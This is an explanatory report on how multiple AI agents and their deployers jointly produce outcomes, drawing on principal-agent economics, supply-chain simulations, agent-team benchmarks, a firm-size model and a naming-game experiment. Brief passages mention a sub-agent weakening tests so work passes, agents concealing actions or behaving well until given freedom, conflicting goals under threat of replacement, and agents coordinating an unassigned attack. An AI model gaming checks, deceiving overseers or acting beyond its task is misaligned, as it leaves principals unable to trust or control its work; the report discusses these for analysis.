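# How several AI agents and the organisations that deploy them jointly produce outcomes

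## What a joint outcome is and how to recognise one

Companies and private users now hand whole tasks to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can place orders, write code or negotiate a purchase over many steps without asking a person at each one. When agents that work for different people interact, the result often depends on how they react to one another and cannot be predicted from any one party's instructions. A joint outcome is a result that depends on the interaction of two or more parties and is not the sum of what each would cause alone. Economists have long studied the same problem among people in firms, supply chains and markets, and most of their vocabulary applies here, although the word "agent" is awkward because it has two meanings.

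### Agents, deployers and principals

An AI agent is a language model in a software loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through the tools it has, observes what happened and starts again. The software around the model turns its text into actions, such as querying a database or placing an order, and feeds the results back as new text. The loop lets an agent try another way if its first attempt fails, unlike a chatbot that answers one question.

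In economics, an agent is anyone who acts for someone else, called the principal, as a manager does for shareholders. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gave the standard definition: one or more principals engage another person to perform a service and delegate some decision-making authority to them. An AI agent usually fits this older sense too.

The deployer is the organisation or person that puts an AI agent to work and sets its task and permissions. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines the term more narrowly, excluding personal, non-professional use. This report uses the wider sense because a shopper's own agent can disrupt a company's agent as easily as a rival firm's can. The deployer is often also the agent's principal, but not always the only one. An airline, for example, may deploy a booking assistant that also acts for the passenger. Economists use the term "common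 agency" for cases where several principals try to influence one agent.

### One principal and one agent

In the basic principal-agent model, a principal delegates a task to an agent who knows or does something the principal cannot see, and the two want at least slightly different things. The unseen part may be a fact about the agent from before the job began (hidden information), such as a used-car seller's knowledge of a bad gearbox, or what the agent does afterwards (hidden action).

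*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives a small example of hidden action. A mine owner employs a worker who has no other job to go to. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work gives a two-thirds chance of a good find, and shirking gives one third. The owner sees the gold but not the effort. Under a fixed wage the worker gains nothing by trying, so he shirks, the owner pays the minimum (zero here), and the expected profit is 1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = $1,000. The owner can instead tie pay to the gold he sees by offering a $100 bonus for a good find only, which is the smallest bonus that makes hard work worthwhile for the worker. Expected profit then rises to 2/3 × 1,900 + 1/3 × 500, or about $1,433.

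Incentives rarely align an agent's decisions fully with what the principal wants. Jensen and Meckling identify three resulting costs: the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on guarantees of good behaviour, and a "residual loss" from decisions that still differ from the ones the principal would have wanted. AI agents can cause residual loss without being lazy or greedy. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare the objectives that designers give an AI system to an incomplete contract, because nobody can write down the right action for every situation, and the system may do something nobody intended in the situations left out.

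Rauba and colleagues want to apply the model to teams in which a supervising AI agent hands subtasks to others. The model involves hidden information and conflicting goals. These teams clearly have the first, because a sub-agent has read documents and worked through steps that the supervisor never sees. The evidence for conflicting goals comes largely from experiments in simulated settings, in several of which an AI system was threatened with replacement, and it is less clear how often such conflicts arise in ordinary work.

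The basic model fits much worse when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose a retailer's AI agent orders stock and a supplier's AI agent forecasts demand. The model has one decision-maker who sets the terms, but the retailer can rewrite only its own agent's instructions. The model also measures loss against one goal, but the retailer wants full shelves with little stock behind them, while the supplier wants steady production runs. And the party that chose badly may not bear the loss, since a foolish order from the retailer's agent may leave unsold goods in the supplier's warehouse. Jensen and Meckling partly recognised this problem when they noted that agency costs arise in any cooperative effort, even one with no clear principal (their example was writing their own paper), but they limited their analysis to owners and managers.

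### Measuring what two agents produce together

What replaces the single principal's goal is a value function, *v*. For any set of agents, *v* is the value that results when exactly those agents operate and everything else stays as it was. When neither acts, *v* = 0. The interaction effect of agents A and B is then

*v*(A,B) − *v*(A) − *v*(B),

that is, the value they produce together minus the values each would produce alone. Suppose the retailer's ordering agent would save 30 by itself (thousands of dollars a month, say) and the supplier's forecasting agent would save 20.

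| Agents in operation | Saving if they fit together | Saving if they overreact |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Retailer's only | 30 | 30 |
| Supplier's only | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 80 | 35 |
| Interaction effect | +30 | −15 |

In the good case, the ordering agent gets the forecast before it orders, so the retailer can carry less spare stock, and the supplier gets the orders early enough to plan production around them. In the bad case, the forecasting agent predicts a busy month and quotes longer delivery times. The ordering agent adds a margin to be safe, and the forecasting agent takes the larger order as proof that demand is rising, so both warehouses fill up even though each step is defensible.

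The good case also shows complementarity, which means that one party's contribution is worth more when the other's is present. The supplier's agent is worth 20 alone but adds 50 when the retailer's is present (80 − 30). The retailer's agent is worth 30 alone but adds 60 when the supplier's is present (80 − 20). The companies cannot each collect what their agent adds, because 50 and 60 total 110 and the agents produce only 80 together. Economists have argued over this problem since Alchian and Demsetz wrote about team production in 1972. A later reply, *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams*, separates teams in which individual contributions are only hard to measure from teams with real synergy, in which they cannot be identified even in principle. Any division of the 80 therefore needs a further rule, such as the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds across every order in which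 the parties could join.

In the bad case, the supplier's agent raises the saving only from 30 to 35. If it costs 10 to run, the two companies together would do better with it switched off, even though it would have paid for itself if the retailer had never bought an agent. This is easy to miss, because a manager who compares this year with last year sees a saving of 35, which is better than either 0 or 30.

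The size of the interaction effect, and sometimes its sign, depends on the scale used to measure it. If costs started at 200, the agents' separate savings of 30 and 20 are cuts of 15% and 10%. Two independent percentage cuts of that size would leave 200 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 153, a saving of 47 rather than 50, so an interaction effect of −3 would reflect only compounding. The formula is also hard to apply in practice because it requires each agent's result with the other turned off, and a retailer cannot turn off its supplier's software.

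### Overreaction in a simulated supply chain

Companies overreacted to one another long before AI. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* describes how Procter & Gamble's managers examined orders for Pampers. Babies used nappies at a steady rate, yet distributors' orders varied more than shop sales, and Procter & Gamble's own orders for materials varied even more. Part of the explanation is that a supplier treats an order both as a request for goods and as evidence about demand. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997) argued that this evidence tends to be distorted.

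*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents do the same. It uses the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each decide every week how much to order. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, deliveries typically take two weeks, and the players are not allowed to talk to each other. A language model played each of the four roles, and the team ran the 25-week game 30 times per model with identical customer demand.

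The agents did well on average. Their best configuration, which used the small model Qwen-3 4B, cut total costs by up to 80% compared with student teams. But costs varied widely between runs. With GPT-5 mini, the mean cost was 3,927 and the worst run cost 8,644. Under the same customer demand, the retailer's orders barely differed from run to run, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. Long and colleagues call this growth of run-to-run instability "agent bullwhip". Having each agent take a majority vote over 10 or even 100 samples of its own answer did not fix it. Telling every agent the current week's customer demand lowered average costs by 7% for Qwen-3 4B, 38% for the older GPT-4o mini, and amounts in between for two other models.

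All four players in this game share one goal, the lowest total cost for the chain. Delay and partial information were therefore enough to cause the trouble, without the diverging interests of the principal-agent model. Real suppliers and retailers also have diverging interests. However, the experiment replaced all four humans at once, so it has no result for one agent alone, and nobody can compute an interaction effect from it.

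### Influence, and the channels it runs through

Influence is the change in one agent's output, or in the final result, when we change another agent's output and hold everything else fixed. It differs from an interaction effect, which concerns value. For example, if we raise the supplier's forecast from 100 cases to 120 and the retailer's agent orders 130 cases instead of 100, the forecast's influence on the order is 30 cases.

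The definition says "all else held fixed" because the two companies' figures may move together only because both agents read the same weather report. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard hierarchy from the study of causes: noticing that two things go together, finding out what happens when someone changes one of them, and working out what would have happened in a past case had one of them been different. Influence belongs to the second and third levels. Language models also vary from run to run, so a tester has to run both versions repeatedly and compare averages. By this standard, the Beer Game result suggests influence but doesn't establish it. Some of the factory's wild orders came from wild orders downstream and some from the factory agent's own inconsistency. To separate them, someone would have to alter a single wholesaler order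 and replay the rest.

An interaction effect can also occur when neither agent influences the other's output. If both companies' agents build up spare stock against the same shortage without communicating, neither changes what the other does, but the second company's stock is mostly wasted.

The most obvious channel between agents is a message, written in ordinary language or sent as a structured request from one program to another. Shared files are a less obvious channel. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected their agents, except in coding tools where one agent hands subtasks to others. But agents working for different employees were already liable to work in the same documents, calendars and code.

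Agents that have no contact with each other can still be connected through prices. Hadfield and Koh point out that if shopping agents misjudge what their owners want, the damage to prices stays small as long as each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and cancel out. If many agents favour the same seller, prices stop reflecting what people want, and buyers who use no agent pay those prices too.

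A shared model is an unusual channel because it can link agents' failures without anything passing between them. Suppose a retailer's agent and its supplier's agent each fail on one day in ten. If they fail independently, both fail on one day in a hundred. If they run on the same model and fail on the same inputs, both may fail on one day in ten. Each agent is as reliable as before, but the supplier's agent, which was meant to cover for the retailer's mistake, is making the same one. Reid and colleagues count these correlated errors among the problems that have no real counterpart in a human workforce, since companies run many copies of a few models.

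### Value, shares and responsibility

How much value the agents create, who receives it and who is responsible for the result are separate questions, but people arguing about AI agents often confuse them. Suppose the retailer has the stronger bargaining position and keeps 60 of the 80 that it and the supplier created. The supplier gets the other 20, exactly what its agent would have saved alone, and may reasonably feel cheated. The total, which economists call the surplus, is still 80. The surplus is the value of a deal to all its parties, minus its costs, before they divide it, so a bad split is not evidence that the surplus is small.

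A joint outcome may also affect people outside the two companies. Suppose the agents reach their 80 by moving deliveries to three in the morning, which neither would have done alone, and the noise does the neighbours harm equivalent to 40. That harm is an externality, a gain or loss that falls on someone who had no say in the decision. (In the AI Act's preamble, ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 13 Deployer* notes that use of a system may affect people other than its deployer.) With the neighbours counted, the pair produces 40, less than the 50 the agents would have saved separately, and the interaction effect changes from +30 to −10. Judging whether two agents work well together therefore requires first deciding whose gains and losses to include in *v*.

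Deciding who should answer for the noise takes more than this arithmetic. The first step is attribution, which means establishing which agents and which principals caused a result. Under the counterfactual test, each agent is a cause, because switching off either one stops the night deliveries. The test offers no way to divide the blame between them, so the law has to add other criteria, such as who could have foreseen the problem or who had the power to stop it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls this a "many hands problem" and argues that the AI Act, which assigns duties by role, leaves out some of the parties involved, such as the outside firms that supply the tools agents use. *Operational Agency* (2026) goes further, arguing that where an agent has picked up a harmful strategy from thousands of others on a shared platform, its conduct may not be traceable to any single human principal's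 choices. How bad this is in practice depends on how much common governance the agents' deployers have, which is how Reid and colleagues sort deployments. A single company can at least read all the logs, whereas the retailer in the example has only its own half.

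## When a team of agents produces more than one agent alone

Joint outcomes are easiest to study inside one organisation, which runs every agent, can read every log and wants one result. For example, a programmer asks a coding assistant for a new feature, and the assistant starts several more agents, gives each a piece of the work and combines their results. Whether such a team does better than one agent working on the whole task depends heavily on the task, and also on whether the comparison includes the extra computing that the team uses.

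### How an orchestrator works, and what it cannot see

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, hands the parts to other agents and combines their answers. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes one working on financial analysis questions. The orchestrator gave one agent the regulatory news, another the company's filings with the US securities regulator and another the effect on operations, then wrote one answer from the three reports. A single agent searched the news, looked briefly at the filings and went through the rest in sequence without examining any of it in depth.

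Each sub-agent has its own context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once. Three sub-agents can therefore take in more text than one, which is much of the reason for using them. But the orchestrator receives only what the sub-agents send back. The agent with the filings might read 200 pages and return a one-page summary. If a clause on page 140 matters only in light of the regulatory news, that agent has no reason to report it, so the agent that would have recognised its importance never sees it.

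This is the hidden information that Rauba and colleagues find in agent teams, and it remains even when all the agents have one owner. Besides not seeing the unshared text, the orchestrator cannot interpret the numerical parameters that produce a sub-agent's behaviour, and it usually gets an explanation written after the fact instead of the reasoning that led to the answer. Rauba and colleagues argue against forwarding everything to the orchestrator because its own window is limited, models tend to lose information in long texts, and an orchestrator that read everything its sub-agents read would have little reason to delegate. That seems right for large tasks. The company could easily forward everything on a small task, but one agent could probably have done that task alone.

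Another concern, for which there is less evidence, is that agents' goals might diverge. A sub-agent might conceal what it is doing, or behave well only until it is given more freedom. Goals can also diverge in a more ordinary way, even when the same company owns both agents. If an orchestrator wants a working program but asks a sub-agent to make the program pass its tests, the sub-agent may weaken the tests instead of fixing the program.

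Economists would use rules to limit what an agent may do, or payments to change its incentives, like the mine owner's $100 bonus. It is hard to see what could serve as such a payment for a language model halfway through a task, so designers probably have to rely mostly on rules, such as narrow permissions, tests that the sub-agent cannot edit and a second agent that checks the result. Rauba and colleagues also propose research on adapting reputation scores, tournaments and internal prediction markets to AI agents.

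### Ten steps at 95%

Teams lose information at handoffs, and small losses compound. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, failures are independent and a single failure ruins the result. The chance that the whole task succeeds is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

or about 60%. With twenty steps it is 36%, and in general it halves every 13.5 steps. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher affiliated with the research group Forethought, asked in an essay of May 2025 whether the success rates of real AI agents have a half-life of this kind.

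A single agent that does all ten steps has the same 60% chance of success, but a team adds handoffs. If ten agents do one step each, and each of the nine handoffs loses something essential 2% of the time, the chance of success falls to 0.60 × 0.98⁹, or about 50%. The agents may be specialists who do their own steps better, but they would have to raise the success rate of every step from 95% to almost 97% to match the single agent.

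*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) explains that splitting a task among agents doesn't provide backups, because each agent has a different subtask and all of them must succeed. Checking the work at each step does improve reliability. In a chain of ten steps that are each 95% reliable, a checker that catches half the errors at each step and gets them fixed raises the reliability of each step to 97.5% and that of the whole chain from about 60% to 78%. This assumes that the checker doesn't share the blind spots of the agent it checks, which is optimistic if both run on the same model.

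In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer based a theory of production on this multiplication. He called it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, including all the parts that worked. In his model a firm's output depends on the product of its workers' reliabilities, so a careful worker is worth more among other careful workers. Kremer used this complementarity to explain why skilled workers cluster in the same firms. The same holds for the steps in the ten-step chain. Raising one step from 95% to 99% adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success if the other nine steps run at 95%, and 3.7 points if they run at 99%. A company that puts one unreliable agent in a chain therefore wastes part of the money it spends on the others.

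In some tasks, by contrast, a team needs only one of its agents to succeed, so adding agents helps even when each one is unlikely to succeed. If ten agents each try a different approach to a problem, each has an independent 10% chance of solving it, and anyone can recognise a solution, then the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Most real tasks mix the two patterns, which is a reason to expect very uneven results from agent teams.

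### Which tasks gain from a team

Kim and colleagues found uneven results across 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, in a study they revised in 2026. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The leading models of 2026 have overtaken all nine. Teams and single agents had the same tools and prompts. The researchers also tried to equalise computing by giving the single agent more rounds of reasoning and each team member fewer.

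The study compared the single agent with four kinds of team. Agents in an independent team have no contact, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator. Agents in a decentralised team debate over several rounds. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members can also talk directly to each other.

| Task set | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
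|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised | about 55%, independent |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised | about 21%, independent |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised | about 56%, independent |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | 27.8%, centralised |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | 44.4%, independent |
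| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | 17.0%, independent |

Kim and colleagues report these as relative changes, so the finance result is a gain of 80.8% and the worst Minecraft result is a loss of 70%. The average change over all the teams and task sets was −0.3%, but this obscures the wide variation between them. The software and command-line figures are imprecise because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks, which gives a margin of error of around 20 percentage points either way.

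The Minecraft transcripts explain the losses well. To make a wall out of a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in the grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third job was necessary, because looking up the recipe takes an instant and every agent can see the inventory. The messages between agents also used computing that the team could have used for reasoning. In finance, by contrast, agents could investigate the news, the filings and the operations separately, without waiting for each other to finish.

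The finance and Minecraft tasks differ in whether each step depends on the one before. They score 0.41 and 0.42 on the researchers' complexity scale, which runs from 0 to 1, so difficulty doesn't explain the difference in results.

Kim and colleagues overstate the support for their rule that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. The evidence is an interaction in their statistical model between the single agent's score and the number of agents. This interaction is only suggestive after they correct for testing many factors at once, and they treat it as a directional pattern once they allow for having just six task sets. The result that holds after both adjustments is that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better. The rule did match 94% of 16 further comparisons on the software and command-line tasks. But decentralised teams improved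 on the office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and centralised teams did worse on the command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded 34% of the time. The 45% threshold is a reasonable rule of thumb, but whether the task can be divided into parts is probably a better guide.

It is also unclear how equal the computing was. Kim and colleagues gave every system an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial (a token is a word or part of one). Yet they report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for centralised teams, although the two had almost the same overall success rate (46.6% and 46.3%). These figures are consistent with the matched budget only if the teams used about three times as many tokens in total, presumably on messages that the budget left out. If so, extra computing may partly explain the teams' gains in finance, and the teams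 did worse in Minecraft despite using more computing.

### What "17 times the errors" means

The study's best-known result is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites this as evidence that uncoordinated agents magnify earlier mistakes. The figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agents already failed on more than half of the tasks.

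The number comes from an analysis of the transcripts that estimates how much extra work arises when coordination between agents fails. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler measure, the team's rate of failed tasks divided by the single agent's. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. In the statistical model, the larger figure had no significant effect on performance once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams. That figure is also slightly odd because the researchers put coordination failures in independent teams at zero, since those agents don't coordinate.

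The breakdown by type of mistake is easier to interpret. In 16–25% of cases, single agents left out something they had already established. Centralised teams did so in only 8%, because the orchestrator noticed gaps when it combined the reports. Hybrid teams have more structure, which added mistakes that a single agent cannot make. In 12% of cases their members misread messages, did conflicting work or lost track of the shared state, compared with 2% for centralised teams.

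### How agent teams break down

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read what agents wrote to each other in failed runs. They studied seven popular frameworks for building agent teams, with GPT-4o and Claude 3, and found failure rates from 41% to 86.7%. Those models are from 2024, so the rates are out of date. The paper's classification of failures has lasted better. It sorts them into 14 types in three groups, and is based on 150 transcripts that experts labelled by hand, to which the researchers later added 1,600 more.

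One group of failures concerns how people set up the team, as when agents ignore their assigned role, repeat finished steps or don't know when to stop. Another group occurs between agents, as when one withholds information that another needs, ignores another agent's input, or guesses at an unclear request instead of asking. The last group concerns checking, as when the team finishes too early or an agent approves work it has barely examined.

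Cemri and colleagues call the middle group "inter-agent misalignment", but few of these failures require an agent to have goals of its own. An agent that doesn't pass on a password format may not know that anyone needs it. As in the Beer Game, missing information is enough to cause most of the problems. A failure rate doesn't show whether a single agent would have done better on the same tasks. Finding the agent responsible for a failed run is also hard.

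*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same patterns in agent teams that estimated probabilities for a series of market questions. In one case the agents worked in sequence, as in the ten-step chain without a checker, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case the agents criticised one another's answers, and an agent that held the correct minority view gave it up under pressure to agree. More communication made that team perform worse, an effect that the chain arithmetic does not include.

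### More agents, or longer thought by one

A company with more computing available can give it to one agent, which then reasons for longer, or divide it among several. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) calls the first option scaling up and the second scaling out, and compares them using the same total amount of computing. This is the right comparison if the company is short of computing. Without a fixed total, a team of ten may do better than one agent only because it used ten times as much computing.

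Ord reported early experiments on the question in *Swarm scaling*, a September 2026 essay. Imas and colleagues summarise his finding, together with one by Bertalanič and Fortuna, as showing that adding agents has diminishing returns and yields roughly half the gain of extending a single agent's reasoning. Their one-sentence summary doesn't specify the models, tasks or budgets, so the "half" is best treated as a rough indication. It fits the handoff arithmetic, since a single agent continuing its own work loses nothing in handoffs.

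But a single agent takes more time when it thinks for longer. To test teams under a time limit, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, gave teams of 1 to 128 agents six hours to rebuild large existing programs from scratch, without internet access. They scored the result by the share of tests it passed. All the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a much later model than any in Kim and colleagues' main comparison. The five programs were the hardest of the 200 in the benchmark and included the video tool FFmpeg and the programming language PHP.

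The average score rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On one program, the document converter pandoc, the researchers also tested 1,024 agents. The score on pandoc rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024, so the final eightfold increase in agents added about four percentage points.

These teams had no orchestrator. Every agent received the same instructions and repeated the same cycle: read the shared notes, announce a task, do it, test it, and merge the result into the common code. Teams of different sizes developed different ways of working. With 8 agents, they agreed on how their parts should connect. With 32, several agents approved a piece of code for PHP, but another found a case in which it failed, so the approval no longer stood and the author repaired the code. With 128, agents chose reviewers with relevant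 experience and returned to them later. In the largest team, several agents specialised in merging other agents' code, so an agent could ask more than one of them and use the first to reply.

Kim and colleagues found that the number of reasoning turns grew faster than the number of agents, with an exponent of 1.72, and concluded that beyond three or four agents each one would have too little computing left to reason well. The two results don't conflict, because Kim and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computing among more agents, whereas Zhan and colleagues fixed the time at six hours and gave each new agent its own computing. Agents in the second study also coordinated largely through shared files and notes, so each one didn't need a separate conversation with every other agent.

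In the pandoc runs, larger teams were faster but used more agent-hours. The team of 128 had passed 30% of the tests at the half-hour check, the team of 32 after an hour, and the team of 8 after an hour and a half. The single agent was still below 30% after two hours but finished at 33.9% after six. Reaching 30% therefore took at most 64, 32, 12 and 6 agent-hours respectively. Agent-hours are a crude measure of cost. Even so, a company has good reason to pay for a hundred agents if it needs a usable draft within the hour, but would do better with one if it can wait six hours.

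The largest runs on record provide less evidence that teams outperform single agents than their size suggests. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), OpenAI's claimed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a group of about ten thousand agents that could message each other. Researchers chose which variant of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and carried insights between groups. Nobody attempted the problem with a single agent, so the interaction effect can't be computed. In a September 2026 interview reported by Imas and colleagues, Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and the rest to single agents that can work for longer. He also said that agents trained together tend to end up working separately instead of dividing the labour.

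### Coase's question about the size of a firm

If a team of 128 agents outperforms a team of 32, why not use an even larger one? Ronald Coase raised the same question about companies in 1937, asking why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone if firms are useful. He answered that organising work inside a firm gets more expensive as the firm grows, until buying from outside becomes cheaper.

Imas and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a model of how AI might change this limit. They begin with a small economy of people. Six coders have a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, six writers have the reverse, and two coordinators have a skill of 1 in both. Everyone also has a coordination score, 0.75 for the specialists and 0.97 for the coordinators.

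A firm's competence, *L*, is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills in coding and writing:

*L* = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing).

The model draws on Kremer in using the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the weaker skill. A coder with 9 in coding and 1 in writing has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer with the reverse. A firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 in each skill, so its competence is 5, nearly three times that of any member alone.

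Output per worker in a firm of *m* people with average coordination *c* is

*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1+*m*)) × (1+*m*)^(*c*−1).

The middle factor stands for the benefits of dividing the work, which come quickly and then level off. The last factor stands for the strain of coordinating with more colleagues, which keeps growing as long as *c* is below 1. For a mixed firm of six, the formula gives 5 × 4.48 × 0.61, or 13.8 per person.

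| Workforce | How they organise | Output per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 coders | Each alone | 3.6 | 21.8 |
| 6 coders | One firm | 5.0 | 29.8 |
| 6 coders, 6 writers | A firm of coders and a firm of writers | 5.0 | 59.5 |
| 6 coders, 6 writers | Two mixed firms of 6 | 13.8 | 165.3 |
| 6 coders, 6 writers | One mixed firm of 12 | 13.2 | 158.9 |
| The same plus 2 coordinators | Two mixed firms of 7 | 13.0 | 182.0 |
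| The same plus 2 coordinators | One mixed firm of 14 | 12.5 | 175.7 |

Mixing coders with writers raises total output from 59.5 to 165.3, an interaction effect of about +106 between the two groups. Coordinators are the least productive people in this economy when they work alone, with a competence of 1 and an output of about 2.3 each, so an employer who tested everyone separately would turn them away. But adding one to each firm raises total output by almost 17, or more than 8 per coordinator. Output per person falls from 13.8 to 13.0 because the average now includes someone who barely codes or writes.

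The best size for a firm follows from the formula. Output per worker stops rising where the gain from dividing work more finely just equals the added strain, and that happens at

*m* = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1.

The best firm size is 6 when coordination is 0.75, which is why the twelve specialists do better in two firms than in one. A coordinator raises a firm's average coordination to 0.78 and its best size to 7. The best size would be between 16 and 17 at 0.90, about 57 at 0.97 and 174 at 0.99. At 1 or above there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker.

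Competence doesn't appear in this last formula. More skilled workers make a firm of any size more productive, but they don't strengthen the case for a larger firm. By the same reasoning, AI models could become far better at coding and writing without there being any more reason to use bigger teams of them.

In the model, firms can rent as many copies of an AI agent as they like for 1 each. An agent with the average person's standalone competence and coordination works best in firms of about seven copies. All fourteen people keep their jobs, though the specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90, because the copies increase supply and push down prices. If the agents' coordination passes 1, a single giant AI firm takes over any market large enough to absorb its output. In a variant where people can earn 1 elsewhere and the AI agents have a skill of 4 in both tasks, all twelve specialists have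 work until the agents' coordination reaches about 0.85, when they all lose it at once.

In the theoretical model, a hundred copies of an agent with a coder's skills would still have a competence of 1.8, because they all lack the same skills. Mixing different AI models might fix this, but the evidence so far is discouraging. When Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models under an orchestrator on the web research tasks, the teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up of the strong model alone. Mixed teams without an orchestrator gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members. However, the models differed more in general ability than in what they were good at, so the tests provide little evidence about real specialists. In the same tests, strong sub-agents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak sub-agents under a strong one, which fits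 poorly with the high value the theoretical model assigns to coordinators.

Imas and colleagues say that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, and they call the output formula "a little 'ad hoc'". Some of the assumptions are important. Coordination is a single number that a firm can average over its members, although in Zhan and colleagues' teams it depended on who reviewed whose work. Firms have no internal hierarchy, so the model cannot be used to compare a team led by an orchestrator with one that debates. In the model, coordination only increases output that someone wants to buy, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated effectively on a task that nobody had given them.

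The argument depends on whether AI agents can achieve a coordination above 1. Imas and colleagues suggest that they might, because copies of one model can pass on their complete working state without loss and share a common objective. Rauba and colleagues deny both points, and the transcripts that Cemri and colleagues collected contain many instances of lost information. Researchers can estimate *c* by measuring how output grows with the number of agents, because the formula makes a large firm's total output grow roughly as *m* to the power *c*. *Avalon-M1* fitted curves of this form to organisations of agents and found an exponent below 1 for the code they produced and above 1 for the public messages they sent. Lines of code are a poor measure of value, but this evidence suggests that the agents, like humans, were still below Coase's limit.

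## How agents' outputs shape each other: the naming-game experiment

Agents can coordinate even when nobody has given them a common task, because each one reacts to what the others produce. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) showed this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* with the naming game, which researchers had already used to study how people come to share words and customs. Language models played two at a time and earned points for picking the same name, and whole groups ended up using a single name. Such a name is a convention, a pattern that a group shares although another would have served equally well, like driving on the left.

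### One round of the game

The standard version has 24 agents running on the same model, and ten letters that serve as names. One encounter goes like this:

1. A program picks two of the 24 agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules as text. Two players choose a letter at the same time. If the letters match, each player gains 100 points, and if they differ, each loses 50. The program shuffles the list of letters every time, so that no letter benefits from coming first.
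3. The text also contains the agent's last five encounters, with both players' letters and the points. Before an agent's first encounter this history is empty.
4. Each agent names a letter first and gives its reason afterwards.
5. The program awards the points, adds the encounter to both histories, drops anything older than five encounters, and picks a new pair.

The text refers only to "Player 1" and "Player 2". It does not mention the other 22 agents, the changing partners or any wish for the whole group to agree.

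Suppose one agent says K and its partner says T. Both lose 50 points, and each will probably try the other's letter on its next partner. In a simpler version with two letters, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 repeated their letter 99.4% of the time if their first encounter was a match, and switched to their partner's letter 97.3% of the time if it was a mismatch. Partners keep changing, so at first most encounters fail. Then one letter gets slightly ahead, agents that use it match more often, and it quickly displaces the rest.

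This happened with all four models that Ashery and colleagues tested: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each in its 70-billion-parameter version, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four are now several generations old. Llama 2 took longer, but the others had settled on a shared letter by round 15. Each round has as many encounters as there are agents, so each agent had played about 30 times by then. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement in a similar number of rounds.

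### A bias that single agents did not show

The rules treat all letters alike, so each should win about equally often over many runs, but some won far more often than others. Individual agents might simply prefer certain letters, and sometimes they do. When the pool was the whole alphabet, agents with no history overwhelmingly chose A, and the groups settled on A too. To look for something beyond this, the team cut the pool to Q and M, between which agents with no history had no statistically significant preference. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, the preprint of the same paper, give the raw counts. (Ariel Flint Ashery, the lead author, publishes under several forms of the surname.)

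| Model | Single agents choosing M with no history | Groups settling on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

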